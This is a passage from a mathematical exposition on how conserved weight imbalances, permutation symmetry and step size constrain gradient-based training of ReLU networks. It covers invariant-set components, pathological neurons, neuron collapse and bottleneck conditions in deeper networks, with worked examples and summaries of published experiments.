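In the two-neuron example, the first neuron has $c_1 = 5 - 9 = -4$, so it moves on a bowl-shaped surface. The second has $c_2 = 5 - 1 = 4$, so it moves on a surface shaped like a cooling tower.

The proof that the first neuron's output weight can never change sign takes two lines and works for any number of inputs. When $c_k$ is negative,

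$$a_k^2 = \lVert w_k\rVert^2 - c_k \ge -c_k > 0.$$

The output weight changes continuously, so it would have to pass through zero to go from positive to negative. At zero, however, the left-hand side would be smaller than $-c_k$. In the example, $a_1$ starts at 3 and stays at or above 2 throughout training, whatever the data. The second neuron obeys $\lVert w_2\rVert^2 = a_2^2 + 4$, so its incoming weights can't all vanish, but its output weight can cross zero.

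Nurisso and colleagues (2024) call a neuron with negative imbalance pathological if the network has a single output. Such a neuron is an obstacle only if its output weight has the opposite sign at the minima. Starting from $(1, -2)$, the linear network's output weight can't change sign either, but that network has global minima with a negative output weight and gradient flow reaches one of them, whereas the one-neuron ReLU network has no such minima.

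### Several outputs

With $e$ outputs, each neuron has a vector $a_k$ of $e$ outgoing weights, and the imbalance becomes $c_k = \lVert w_k\rVert^2 - \lVert a_k\rVert^2$. A negative imbalance still keeps the outgoing weights from all being zero at once, but any one of them can now reach zero if the others are large enough.

For example, let a neuron have outgoing weights $(1, 0)$ and incoming weights of total squared length $0.5$, so that $c = -0.5$. Keep the incoming weights fixed and turn the outgoing ones through

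$$a(\varphi) = (\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$$

from 0° to 180°. Their length is always 1, so the imbalance never changes, yet the first outgoing weight goes from 1 to $-1$. With one output this detour doesn't exist, because the only way from a positive number to a negative one is through zero.

The same holds for the incoming weights when the imbalance is positive. They can't all be zero at once, but with two or more inputs they can move around the origin. With a single input and no bias, the incoming weight can't change sign. This helped the start $(2, -1)$ in the opening example by keeping $w$ positive and the neuron on.

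### Counting the components

Each of the $n$ equations contains the weights of only one neuron, and in a two-layer network no two hidden neurons share a weight. Nurisso and colleagues use this to prove that the invariant set is the product of the neurons' surfaces, so its points are all the combinations of one point from each surface. Every surface with two pieces therefore doubles the number of components.

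$n_+$ is the number of neurons with positive imbalance, and $n_-$ is the number with negative imbalance. A neuron's surface is in two pieces exactly when the neuron has positive imbalance and a single input, or negative imbalance and a single output. The last column of the table gives the count for ten neurons without biases, six with positive imbalance and four with negative.

| Inputs $d$ | Outputs $e$ | Components without biases | Components with biases | Ten neurons, no biases |
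|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 1 | more than 1 | $1$ | $1$ | 1 |
| 1 | more than 1 | $2^{n_+}$ | $1$ | 64 |
| more than 1 | 1 | $2^{n_-}$ | $2^{n_-}$ | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | $2^{n_+ + n_-}$ | $2^{n_-}$ | 1,024 |

Biases change the table because a hidden neuron's bias acts as one more incoming weight. The imbalance includes its square, and even in a network with one input, each hidden neuron has two incoming weights, which together form a vector that can move around the origin. This removes the obstacle on the input side but not the one on the output side. A bias added to the final output belongs to no hidden neuron and can take any value, so it doesn't affect the count.

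The row with several inputs and one output matters most in practice because it covers networks that predict a single number or choose between two classes. In this row, two weight settings on the same invariant set lie in the same component exactly when each pathological neuron's output weight has the same sign in both. The signs must match because, as proved above, no continuous path can change them. Matching signs are also enough, because any two points on the same bowl can be joined through its tip. To reach the tip, at $\sqrt{-c_k}$ or $-\sqrt{-c_k}$, we shrink a pathological neuron's incoming weights to zero while adjusting its output weight to preserve the imbalance. Neurons whose imbalance isn't negative already have connected surfaces.

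The theorem also counts holes of every dimension, but holes don't disconnect a set. A cooling tower, for instance, has one circular hole, enclosed by its waist, and is still in one piece. Exchanging neurons maps many of the $2^{n_-}$ components onto one another, so fewer of them are truly different.

Gradient flow does not necessarily follow a path that exists inside a connected component. For example, the weights of a neuron that is off on every training example never change, even when its imbalance is positive and its surface is connected.

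### Zero imbalance

When $c_k = 0$, the two cones touch, so the surface is connected and counts as a single piece. Yet the output weight still can't change sign during training.

The only way from one cone to the other leads through the tip, where the incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The flow slows down too much near the tip to get there. To see this, write the rate of change of the output weight as

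$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = w_k \cdot D_k,$$

where $D_k$ is minus the average of the training inputs on which the neuron is on, each weighted by the slope of the loss at the current output. Under squared error, the loss never rises, so the length of $D_k$ stays below some bound $M$. On the cone, $\lVert w_k\rVert = |a_k|$, and the output weight can shrink at a rate of at most $M|a_k|$. It follows that

$$|a_k(t)| \ge |a_k(0)|\,e^{-Mt},$$

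which is positive at every finite time. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, state the result as a lemma: from a nonzero start with $|a_k| = \lVert w_k\rVert$, the two sides stay equal and positive, and the sign of $a_k$ never changes. In their 2026 paper, Nurisso and colleagues prove a more general version, in which gradient flow can't reach the tips or similar singular points of an invariant set in finite time if it starts away from them.

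A run can still approach the tip without ever arriving, as the one-neuron network does from $(1, -1)$.

The number of components therefore understates how restricted gradient flow is when some imbalances are zero. Ten neurons with zero imbalance have a connected invariant set, but there are 1,024 possible sign patterns, and gradient flow can't change one into another.

Weights drawn independently from a continuous distribution have a nonzero imbalance with probability one, but theorists often deliberately choose starts where it is zero. Boursier and colleagues draw the incoming weights at random and then set each output weight to plus or minus the length of its neuron's incoming weight vector, so they only need to follow the incoming weights. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, assume that $|a_k| \ge \lVert w_k\rVert$ for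 every neuron. This simplifies the analysis because every output weight then keeps its sign throughout training.

Training can succeed with fixed signs if the network starts with neurons of the signs it needs. Boursier and colleagues proved that gradient flow from the initialisations they study reaches zero loss when the training inputs are mutually orthogonal and the initial weights are small enough. The proof also requires mild conditions on the desired outputs and suitable neurons of both signs. At least one neuron with a positive output weight must not point away from any example with a positive desired output, and at least one with a negative output weight must not point away from any example with a negative desired output.

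### An experiment with two neurons

Nurisso and colleagues tested the obstacle in their 2024 paper on a task for which the required sign is obvious. The target function was

$$F(x_1, x_2) = -(x_1 + x_2),$$

and the training data were 8,000 points drawn uniformly from the unit square. The network had two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. One neuron is enough to represent the target exactly, for instance with incoming weights $(1, 1)$ and output weight $-1$. But the target is negative on the square, and each neuron's ReLU output is zero or positive, so at least one output weight has to be negative.

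The researchers drew all weights uniformly between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$. They then rescaled each neuron so that its imbalance was either $-0.1$ or $0.1$, and controlled the signs of the output weights. They trained the network by gradient descent on the mean squared error with a step size of 0.01. The imbalances are only approximately conserved when the steps are finite, but at this step size they changed by less than one percent during training.

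They compared two kinds of start, both with two positive output weights:

| Imbalances | Components of the invariant set | What happened to the output weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-0.1, -0.1)$ | 4 | both stayed positive | poor fit |
| $(-0.1, +0.1)$ | 2 | the second became negative | learned the target |

In the first case, neither output weight could fall below $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. In the second case, the output weight of neuron 2 passed through zero at the narrowest part of its one-sheeted hyperboloid, where the vector of its incoming weights has length about 0.32.

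How bad the obstructed fit must be is easy to calculate. With two positive output weights, the network's output is never negative. The target is never positive, so the error at each point is at least $x_1 + x_2$, and the mean squared error is at least the average of $(x_1 + x_2)^2$. For a uniform point on the square, $x_1 + x_2$ has mean 1 and variance $\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac16$. The average square is the squared mean plus the variance, which gives

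$$1 + \tfrac16 = \tfrac76 \approx 1.17.$$

On a random sample of 8,000 points, the exact bound differs from this by about 0.01. A network that outputs zero everywhere on the square attains the bound, so training in the obstructed component can do no better than that network, however long it continues, while the global minimum has zero loss.

Adding more neurons would not have helped if they too had been pathological with positive output weights. ReLU is convex, meaning its graph only bends upwards, and a sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex. Such a network can therefore compute only convex functions that are never negative, whatever its width. One neuron whose output weight can be negative is enough to make the target attainable.

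The experiment shows that the obstacle can determine whether training succeeds, at least when the initialisation is chosen to produce it. It doesn't show how often this happens by chance, because the researchers set both the imbalances and the signs by hand. When a neuron has many inputs, random initialisation rarely gives it an output weight larger than all its incoming weights together.

### Do the imbalances only label equivalent networks?

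In the blog post *PSA*, Lucius Bushnaq considers what the conserved quantities of neural networks reveal about a model's inner workings. He argues that they reveal very little and are "mostly boring". The energy of a ball of gas is informative because a high-energy ball behaves very differently from a low-energy one. The imbalance of a ReLU neuron, by contrast, is just a coordinate along a direction in which the loss is flat, and two networks that differ only in this coordinate compute the same function.

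The objection is right about the functions that an invariant set contains. Take any neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are not zero. Nurisso and colleagues prove that exactly one rescaling gives it any desired imbalance $c$, namely the one with

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{c + \sqrt{c^2 + 4\lVert w_k\rVert^2 a_k^2}}{2\lVert w_k\rVert^2}.$$

Every invariant set therefore contains parameters for every function that the network can compute, so the initial choice of imbalances does not restrict which of these functions it can represent.

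But the function may be missing from some components, because rescaling can't change the sign of an output weight. On the invariant set with imbalances $(-0.1, -0.1)$, the network can represent the target $-(x_1 + x_2)$ only where at least one output weight is negative, so the run that started with two positive output weights can't reach it. Nurisso and colleagues (2026) point out that the initialisation can make some functions unreachable in this way, whatever the loss or the data.

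Networks that compute the same function can also train differently. A commenter on Bushnaq's post noted that rescaling changes the gradient but not the function. If we multiply the incoming weights by $\alpha$ and the outgoing weights by $1/\alpha$, their gradients are multiplied by $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$ respectively. This is why one of the starts $(2, -1)$ and $(1, -2)$ reached a global minimum and the other got stuck at a loss of 0.5. Two points with the same function and loss can lie on invariant sets of different shapes, so the imbalance can affect training even where we can learn nothing from it about the finished network.

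It follows that rescaling before training can remove the obstacle without changing the initial function. The first neuron of the two-neuron example has $w_1 = (1, 2)$, $a_1 = 3$ and an imbalance of $-4$. To change the imbalance to $4$, the formula gives

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{4 + \sqrt{16 + 180}}{10} = 1.8.$$

Multiplying the incoming weights by $\sqrt{1.8} \approx 1.34$ and dividing the output weight by the same factor raises the squared length of the incoming weights from 5 to 9 and lowers the square of the output weight from 9 to 5. The network still gives the same output for every input, but this neuron's output weight can now cross zero.

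Nurisso and colleagues recommend positive imbalances for all neurons as a simple safeguard. With several inputs and one output, the invariant set is then connected and contains parameters for every function the network can compute with nonzero neurons. Bushnaq's objection therefore holds in that case, at least for topology. The imbalances may still affect training speed and which minimum training finds, but they no longer separate the starting point from any minimum.

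## Does exchanging neurons free a trapped start?

### A copy of the optimum in the right component

Training needs to find only one of an optimum's permuted copies, and some of these may lie in the same component as the start. This is possible even though $n_-$ pathological neurons give $2^{n_-}$ components, which makes a start seem unlikely to share one with a given optimum.

For example, let the target be

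$$F(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2),$$

with training inputs spread over the whole plane. A network with two hidden neurons can match this target only if one output weight is positive and the other is negative. Suppose the start has imbalances $-3.75$ and $-15.9375$, with $a_1$ positive and $a_2$ negative. The first row of the table gives a global minimum that has the same imbalances but the opposite signs, so gradient flow can't reach it.

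| Weight setting | $w_1$ | $a_1$ | $c_1$ | $w_2$ | $a_2$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum out of reach | (0, 0.5) | −2 | −3.75 | (0.25, 0) | 4 | −15.9375 |
| Neurons exchanged | (0.25, 0) | 4 | −15.9375 | (0, 0.5) | −2 | −3.75 |
| Exchanged and rescaled | (0.5, 0) | 2 | −3.75 | (0, 0.25) | −4 | −15.9375 |

Exchanging the neurons gives the right signs but puts the imbalances in the wrong order. To fix this, we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 2 and halve its output weight, and do the reverse for the second neuron. The resulting setting, in the last row, still computes the target and has the same imbalances and signs as the start, so it lies in the start's component. No topological barrier separates the two, though gradient flow might still fail to find this setting.

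Exchanging neurons in the trapped start itself would not free it. Gradient flow treats all hidden neurons alike, so the new run would be the old run with its neurons renumbered, and its loss would be the same at every moment.

### Which components are equivalent?

Nurisso and colleagues (2024) group the components that permutation and rescaling map to one another, and call each group an effective component. They label a component by its sign vector, whose entry for each pathological neuron is $1$ if the neuron's output weight is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. For networks with several inputs and one output, they prove that every point of one component has an equivalent point in another exactly when the entries of the two sign vectors have the same sum.

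Suppose first that the sums are equal. Then both vectors contain the same number of positive entries, so some reordering of the pathological neurons turns one vector into the other. Reordering may put the imbalances in the wrong places, as it did in the example, but rescaling can restore them without changing the signs. A pathological neuron always has a nonzero output weight, so we can rescale it to any negative imbalance.

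Now suppose that the first component has more positive signs than the second. It contains a point at which all the non-pathological neurons also have positive output weights. Any point in the second component has fewer positive output weights among its pathological neurons, and no more among the others, so its total is smaller. Permutation and rescaling preserve this total, so no point in the second component is equivalent to the chosen point in the first. If the first component has fewer positive signs, the same argument works with negative output weights.

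The sum is $n_-$ when all signs are positive, and it falls by 2 with each sign that becomes negative, down to $-n_-$. It can therefore take $n_- + 1$ values, so the $2^{n_-}$ components form only $n_- + 1$ effective components. For ten pathological neurons, 1,024 components reduce to 11.

These 11 groups have very different sizes. Only one component has ten positive signs, while 252 have five positive and five negative. If each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, a start has a 25 percent chance of landing in the largest group and a 0.1 percent chance of having only positive signs.

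### Two pathological neurons

With two pathological neurons and no others, there are four components. The two with mixed signs are equivalent, which leaves three effective components. The table shows which of them contain a perfect solution for each of three targets. For the first target, the inputs come from the unit square, and for the other two they cover the plane.

| Signs of $(a_1, a_2)$ | Sum | $-(x_1 + x_2)$ | $\max(0,x_1) - \max(0,x_2)$ | $\max(0,x_1) + \max(0,x_2)$ |
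|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(+, +)$ | 2 | no | no | yes |
| $(+, -)$ | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| $(-, +)$ | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| $(-, -)$ | −2 | yes | no | no |

The first target needs only one neuron with a negative output weight. The other neuron contributes nothing if its incoming weights are zero, whatever the sign of its output weight, so a mixed start has a perfect solution available. The obstructed start in the two-neuron experiment had the signs $(+, +)$. Permutation can't help it, because exchanging two positive neurons still leaves two positive neurons.

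None of the four components contains solutions for all three targets. Permuting neurons reduces the number of cases in which the start and the optimum are truly separated, but some remain.

### One flexible neuron can be enough

When some neurons are not pathological, an optimum may have equivalent copies in components with different sums. The theorem requires every point of one component to have an equivalent copy in the other, but a single optimum can have one even if other points do not.

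Take the target $\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$ again, now with imbalances $-3.75$ and $3.75$. One global minimum has

$$w_1 = (0, 0.5),\quad a_1 = -2,\quad w_2 = (2, 0),\quad a_2 = 0.5.$$

Exchanging the neurons and restoring the imbalances gives another:

$$w_1 = (0.5, 0),\quad a_1 = 2,\quad w_2 = (0, 2),\quad a_2 = -0.5.$$

The pathological neuron's output weight is negative in the first component and positive in the second, so the sign sums are $-1$ and $1$. Both components contain a perfect solution for this target, although they count as different effective components.

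We can turn this into a general condition. Suppose a function needs at least $P$ neurons with positive output weights and $N$ with negative ones, and $P + N$ neurons are enough to compute it. Let the start have $p$ positive and $m$ negative pathological neurons, and $f$ neurons that aren't pathological. Its component contains weights for the function exactly when

$$\max(P - p,\, 0) + \max(N - m,\, 0) \le f.$$

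The left-hand side is the number of missing signs, and each non-pathological neuron can supply one. In the two-neuron experiment, one negative sign was missing, so the start with $f = 0$ failed and the start with $f = 1$ succeeded.

### The breast-cancer experiment

Nurisso and colleagues also looked for the obstacle on real data. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with two to nine hidden neurons on the Wisconsin breast-cancer dataset, where the task is to classify tumours as benign or malignant. For each width, they varied the number of non-pathological neurons from none to all, which gives 52 settings, and trained from 100 random initialisations in each.

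The average test loss (binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers) fell as the number of non-pathological neurons rose. The loss depended on the number of these neurons, not their share of the hidden layer, so adding pathological neurons did not make up for a lack of non-pathological ones.

The condition above explains part of this pattern, since it requires a certain number of flexible neurons whatever the width. But missing signs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the signs of the output weights are random, those of nine pathological neurons all match in only 2 of 512 cases. Wide networks should then rarely lack a sign, and would be affected only if the task needs several neurons of one sign.

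A negative imbalance can also make a neuron switch off, as happened to the one-neuron network that started from $(1, -2)$. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the topological one, because changing a neuron's imbalance from positive to negative produces both. A more direct test would compare starts with the same imbalances but different sign sums, and measure training loss, since test loss also depends on how well the network generalises.

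### Identical neurons stay identical

Permutation makes more optima available, but it can also confine a training run, although it gives no conserved quantity like the imbalance. If two hidden neurons start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, exchanging them changes nothing, so their gradients are equal too. They receive the same update at every step and never separate.

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) proves that if two neurons in the same hidden layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, stochastic gradient descent keeps them identical at any learning rate and batch size. A hidden layer of ten neurons has 45 pairs, and each pair has its own set of weight settings that training can't leave.

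Two identical neurons compute the same function as one neuron with twice the output weight. A two-neuron network that starts with identical neurons can't learn $\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$, which needs two different neurons. It can still represent $-(x_1 + x_2)$ on the unit square, for instance with incoming weights $(1, 1)$ and output weight $-0.5$ in both neurons. With a third, different neuron, the network could also learn the first function, because the identical pair could represent one term and the third neuron the other. If all neurons start identical, however, the network can only compute what a single neuron can, whatever its width. Random initialisation avoids this problem with probability one.

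Şimşek and colleagues prove that gradient flow can't make two different neurons identical in finite time if the loss is smooth, a condition that excludes ReLU networks. Suppose two neurons that started out different became equal at some moment. Exchanging them throughout the run gives a second gradient-flow run, which passes through the same point at the same moment. For a smooth loss, only one run can pass through a given point at a given time, so the two runs would have to be the same from the beginning. The neurons would then have been equal from the start, which contradicts the assumption. They can still become equal in the limit of infinite time.

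Stochastic gradients can drive neurons together even when this raises the loss. Chen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the loss $\tfrac14(z^2 - 1)^2$ of a single number $z$, which has minima at $1$ and $-1$ and a local maximum at $0$. They add random noise of strength $\zeta z$, which vanishes at $z = 0$ just as the noise in the difference between two neurons vanishes when the neurons are equal. Near zero, gradient descent makes $\log|z|$ grow at rate 1, but the noise lowers this rate by $\zeta^2/2$. When $\zeta$ exceeds $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, $z$ collapses to the local maximum at zero and stays there.

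The researchers then examined two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with the smooth activation GELU in place of ReLU. After training, many layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. Staying longer at a high learning rate before lowering it also left fewer distinct neurons but gave higher test accuracy, so having fewer of them didn't mean that training had failed.

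### Does the set of identical neurons form a wall?

A set that training can't cross might divide parameter space into separate regions, even if random starts never lie on the set itself. Whether it does depends on its codimension, which is how many fewer dimensions it has than the surrounding space. For example, a line in a plane has codimension 1 and divides the plane in two, but a path can go around a point, which has codimension 2.

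Two neurons coincide when all their weights agree. In a two-layer network with $d$ inputs and one output, each neuron has $d$ incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so this takes $d + 1$ equations, and the set where the two neurons coincide has codimension $d + 1$. Even with one input the codimension is 2, so the set doesn't divide the parameter space. Each neuron is then a point in a plane, with its two weights as coordinates, and two points in a plane can change places by moving around each other, which they couldn't do on a line.

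Şimşek and colleagues show what happens when each neuron has only one parameter. The order of the $n$ parameters then divides the space into $n!$ regions, and gradient flow can't leave the region in which it starts. One of their examples is the loss

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \log\!\Big(\tfrac12\big((w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2 + (w_1w_2 - 2)^2\big) + 1\Big),$$

with global minima at $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. The line $w_1 = w_2$ separates them, so a run that starts with $w_1 > w_2$ can reach only $(2, 1)$. This does no harm, because the two halves are mirror images and each contains a global minimum.

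In a ReLU network, the conserved imbalances slightly change the number of independent equations two neurons must satisfy to coincide. Two neurons with different imbalances can never coincide. If their imbalances are equal, exchanging them gives another point of the same invariant set, as Nurisso and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. One of the $d + 1$ equations then follows from the others up to a sign, so the set where the neurons coincide has codimension $d$ within the invariant set. For a single input without a bias, this set is a wall, but the regions it separates are again mirror images.

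### A wall that does harm

Walls become a problem when a network shares weights between neurons. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (Xie and Smidt, 2025) found this for equivariant networks, which share weights so that transforming the input, for example by reordering its entries, transforms the output in the corresponding way.

In one of their examples, three of the inputs are interchangeable and feed three hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies its own input by $\theta_1$ and the other two by $\theta_2$, so the three neurons have the weights

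$$\begin{pmatrix} \theta_1 & \theta_2 & \theta_2 \\ \theta_2 & \theta_1 & \theta_2 \\ \theta_2 & \theta_2 & \theta_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All three neurons coincide when $\theta_1 = \theta_2$. This single equation defines a set of codimension 1, which cuts the space of allowed weights in two. Exchanging only two of the neurons would give a matrix without the required form, so this symmetry of the unrestricted network doesn't make the two halves copies of each other. The global minimum may therefore lie in only one of them.

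Xie and Smidt prove that the restricted network must have a second minimum if it has one off the wall, its loss rises far from the origin, and no critical point is flat in any direction. To see whether the second minimum could be spurious, they trained such a network to imitate another with the same structure, so that zero loss was possible. They set the other weights to their correct values, varied the initial $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and ran 100 steps of gradient descent from each start. Starts in one region reached the global minimum, while those in the other ended at a spurious one. When Xie and Smidt rescaled $\theta_1$ so that both parameters had equal weight in the gradient, the boundary between the regions was exactly the line where the neurons coincide.

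They then removed the weight sharing and continued training from the spurious minimum. Without the sharing, that point was a saddle, and the network escaped to a global minimum whose weights were a permuted version of the correct ones. In this case permutation did free a trapped run, but only because training could pass through weights that weren't equivariant.

### How large steps allow neurons to merge

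Gradient descent moves in jumps, so a run could land on a set that gradient flow only approaches, or jump across it. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, derive a step size below which neurons can't merge. Write $\theta_i$ for all the weights of neuron $i$ and $\Theta$ for the weights of all neurons together. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ is

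$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \eta\, U_i(\Theta),$$

where $U$ is the update rule. For gradient descent, $U$ is minus the gradient. The proof makes two assumptions:

- Exchanging neurons before an update gives the same result as exchanging them afterwards. The technical term for this property is permutation equivariance.
- Similar weight settings receive similar updates: $\lVert U(\Theta) - U(\Theta')\rVert \le K\lVert \Theta - \Theta'\rVert$ for some constant $K$.

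Let $\Theta'$ be $\Theta$ with neurons $i$ and $j$ exchanged. By the first assumption, neuron $i$ receives in $\Theta'$ the update that neuron $j$ receives in $\Theta$, and vice versa. The change in the updates of these two neurons alone therefore contributes $2\lVert U_i - U_j\rVert^2$ to $\lVert U(\Theta) - U(\Theta')\rVert^2$. The two weight settings themselves differ by $2\lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert^2$ in squared distance. The second assumption then gives

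$$\lVert U_i - U_j\rVert \le K\lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert,$$

and so one step changes the distance between the neurons by a limited factor:

$$(1 - \eta K)\,\lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\theta_i' - \theta_j'\rVert \;\le\; (1 + \eta K)\,\lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert.$$

If $\eta$ is below $1/K$, the lower bound is positive for any two different neurons, so they remain different. At or above $1/K$, the lower bound no longer rules out merging. The upper bound holds at every step size and is zero for identical neurons, so they can never split.

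The smallest example has two neurons with one parameter each and the loss $\tfrac{K}{4}(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^2$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the difference $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ by $1 - \eta K$. If $\eta < 1/K$, the neurons approach each other without meeting, and if $\eta = 1/K$, they merge in one step. If $1/K < \eta < 2/K$, they move past each other at every step while the loss still falls, so gradient descent crosses the boundary $\theta_1 = \theta_2$, which gradient flow cannot cross.

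For gradient descent, $K$ bounds the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Sharpness varies over parameter space, and Yang and colleagues suggest treating $K$ as its local value, so the critical step size can change during training. They also show that Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, satisfies the first assumption if each neuron's averages count as part of the neuron. ReLU networks generally violate the second assumption at their kinks, where the gradient jumps.

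### The shape of the neuron cloud

Yang and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from these bounds. If we plot every neuron as a point, the neurons form a cloud. Below the critical step size, training can stretch and bend this cloud but cannot tear it or glue parts of it together. For example, a cloud that fills out a sphere may be deformed, but it keeps the topology of a sphere.

To test this, they trained a network with 1,024 sigmoid hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The neurons started at random positions on the surface of a sphere. A sphere's first three Betti numbers are 1, 0 and 1, because it is in one piece, has no circular hole and encloses one cavity. They estimated these numbers during training by linking neurons that were closer together than a quarter of the diameter of the cloud of neurons, and averaged the results over ten runs for each learning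 rate.

With gradient descent, the Betti numbers stayed the same at a learning rate of 0.02 and changed at 0.5. With Adam, they changed even at the smaller of the two learning rates, but only after some time. Sharpness rose during training, which lowered the critical step size, and the topology began to change once $1/K$ was small enough. The network reached good test accuracy in all cases, including the runs that preserved the cloud's shape.

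The experiment agrees with the theory, but the theorem guarantees less for a finite network than the picture of a sphere suggests. The 1,024 neurons are separate points, and the theorem guarantees only that no two of them merge. Whether they appear to form a sphere depends on the distance at which the researchers link neighbours. Small changes in the distances between points can add up over many steps, so the estimated Betti numbers could change even if every step were below the critical size.

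Preventing neurons from becoming identical also doesn't make an optimum unreachable. Neurons with two or more weights can move around one another to any arrangement of distinct points. If an optimum appears to require two identical neurons, there is an equally good one nearby in which they differ. For example, if both output weights are $-0.5$, they can become $-0.4$ and $-0.6$ without changing the function. By contrast, a pathological neuron's fixed sign can exclude every weight setting that computes the target.

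## Do the barriers exist in deeper networks and networks with several outputs?

In a two-layer network, no two hidden neurons share a weight, so we could count the components of the invariant set one neuron at a time. In a deeper network, a weight between two hidden neurons is an outgoing weight of the first and an incoming weight of the second. It enters both imbalances, so the neurons' surfaces are no longer independent. Nurisso and colleagues (2026) determine when the invariant set is connected for any feed-forward ReLU network (one whose connections form no loops), even if some connections skip layers or are missing.

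### Squared weights as a flow

Write $\theta_{uv}$ for the weight of the connection from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$. The imbalance of a hidden neuron $v$ is

$$c_v = \sum_{u \to v}\theta_{uv}^2 - \sum_{v \to w}\theta_{vw}^2,$$

and gradient flow conserves it at every depth. The same equation describes water in a system of pipes, if we read each squared weight as the amount flowing through a pipe. A neuron with imbalance 3 takes in 3 units more than it passes on, and a neuron with imbalance $-3$ passes on 3 units more than it takes in. The network's inputs can supply any amount and its outputs can drain any amount, because they have no imbalance to conserve.

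For every choice of imbalances, there is a flow that produces them. We start with one unit in every pipe. If a neuron's imbalance is too low, we add flow along a path from an input to that neuron. If it is too high, we add flow along a path from the neuron to an output. The inflow and outflow of the neurons along the way rise by the same amount, so only the chosen neuron's imbalance changes, and we can correct the neurons one after another.

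The invariant set is connected exactly when a suitable flow still exists whichever single connection we delete. Nurisso and colleagues take this test from a general theorem by Santiago López de Medrano, but a short argument also proves it. The possible flows solve a system of linear equations and can't be negative, so they form a convex set. If we fix the signs of all the weights, taking square roots of the flows gives one connected piece of the invariant set, and each choice of signs gives such a piece. Two pieces that differ in the sign of one weight touch if that weight can be zero, which amounts to deleting its connection. If the weight can't be zero, no path can change its sign, so the invariant set is disconnected.

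The same argument gives the number of components. If $b$ connections are indispensable, their weights cannot change sign but all others can, so there are $2^b$ components. In a two-layer network with several inputs and one output, the indispensable connections are the outgoing ones of the pathological neurons, which gives the familiar $2^{n_-}$.

### Bottleneck neurons

Deleting a connection usually does no harm because the flow can take another route. It can do harm only at a bottleneck neuron, which is a hidden neuron with a single outgoing connection (an out-bottleneck) or a single incoming one (an in-bottleneck).

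The pure ancestors of an out-bottleneck $v$ are $v$ itself and all neurons whose every path to an output runs through $v$. A group $T$ of pure ancestors is forward-stable if every connection from a member other than $v$ leads to another member. A signal that enters such a group can leave it only through the one outgoing connection of $v$.

Nurisso and colleagues prove that the invariant set is connected if and only if

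$$\sum_{u \in T} c_u \ge 0$$

for every out-bottleneck and every forward-stable group $T$ of its pure ancestors, and the mirror-image condition holds for every in-bottleneck, with the arrows reversed and $\le$ in place of $\ge$.

One half of the proof is simple addition. When we add up the imbalances in $T$, every connection inside the group appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. What remains is the flow $F$ that enters the group from outside, minus the square of the bottleneck's output weight:

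$$\sum_{u\in T} c_u = F - \theta_{\text{out}}^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_{\text{out}}^2 \ge -\sum_{u\in T} c_u.$$

If the sum is negative, the output weight can never be zero, so it keeps its sign. The argument for a pathological neuron in a two-layer network is the special case in which $T$ contains only $v$. For the other half, the researchers use a 1958 theorem by Alan Hoffman on when a network can carry a flow within given limits.

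If the sum is exactly zero, the output weight can vanish only when the group also receives no input, so the whole group is cut off from the rest of the network. As with the two cones that touch at their tips, the set is connected in the theorem's sense, but gradient flow can't cross from one part to the other.

### A barrier that one neuron's imbalance doesn't reveal

Nurisso and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a network of three hidden neurons, numbered 2, 3 and 4. Neuron 4 is an out-bottleneck, and the other two are its pure ancestors. The imbalances are

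$$c_2 = \theta^2 - 6, \qquad c_3 = 1, \qquad c_4 = 3,$$

where $\theta$ is the starting value of one weight from an input to neuron 2. They add up to $\theta^2 - 2$, so the set is disconnected if $\theta$ is positive and below $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. (The paper prints the sum as $\theta^2 - 4$, which doesn't fit its own threshold of $\sqrt2$.)

With $\theta = 1$, neuron 2 must pass on 5 units more than it takes in. Neurons 3 and 4 can absorb only $1 + 3 = 4$ of them, so at least one unit has to leave through the output connection, and the output weight must have absolute value at least 1. With $\theta = \sqrt3$, the excess is only 3 units. Neurons 3 and 4 can absorb all of it and take their fourth unit from the inputs, so the output weight can be zero.

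The researchers trained this network on the target of the two-neuron experiment, $-(x_1 + x_2)$, which again requires a negative output weight. Training failed from $\theta = 1$ and succeeded from $\theta = \sqrt3$. Neuron 4 has an imbalance of 3 in both cases, so it would be harmless under the rule for two-layer networks, but here the obstacle comes from a neuron earlier in the network.

### Fully connected networks

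This complication disappears in a fully connected network with at least two neurons in every hidden layer. Flow from a neuron in an earlier layer can always bypass any given neuron in the next layer, so a bottleneck's only pure ancestor is the bottleneck itself. The theorem then has two simple consequences.

- With several inputs and several outputs, there are no bottlenecks, and the invariant set is connected at any depth and from any start.
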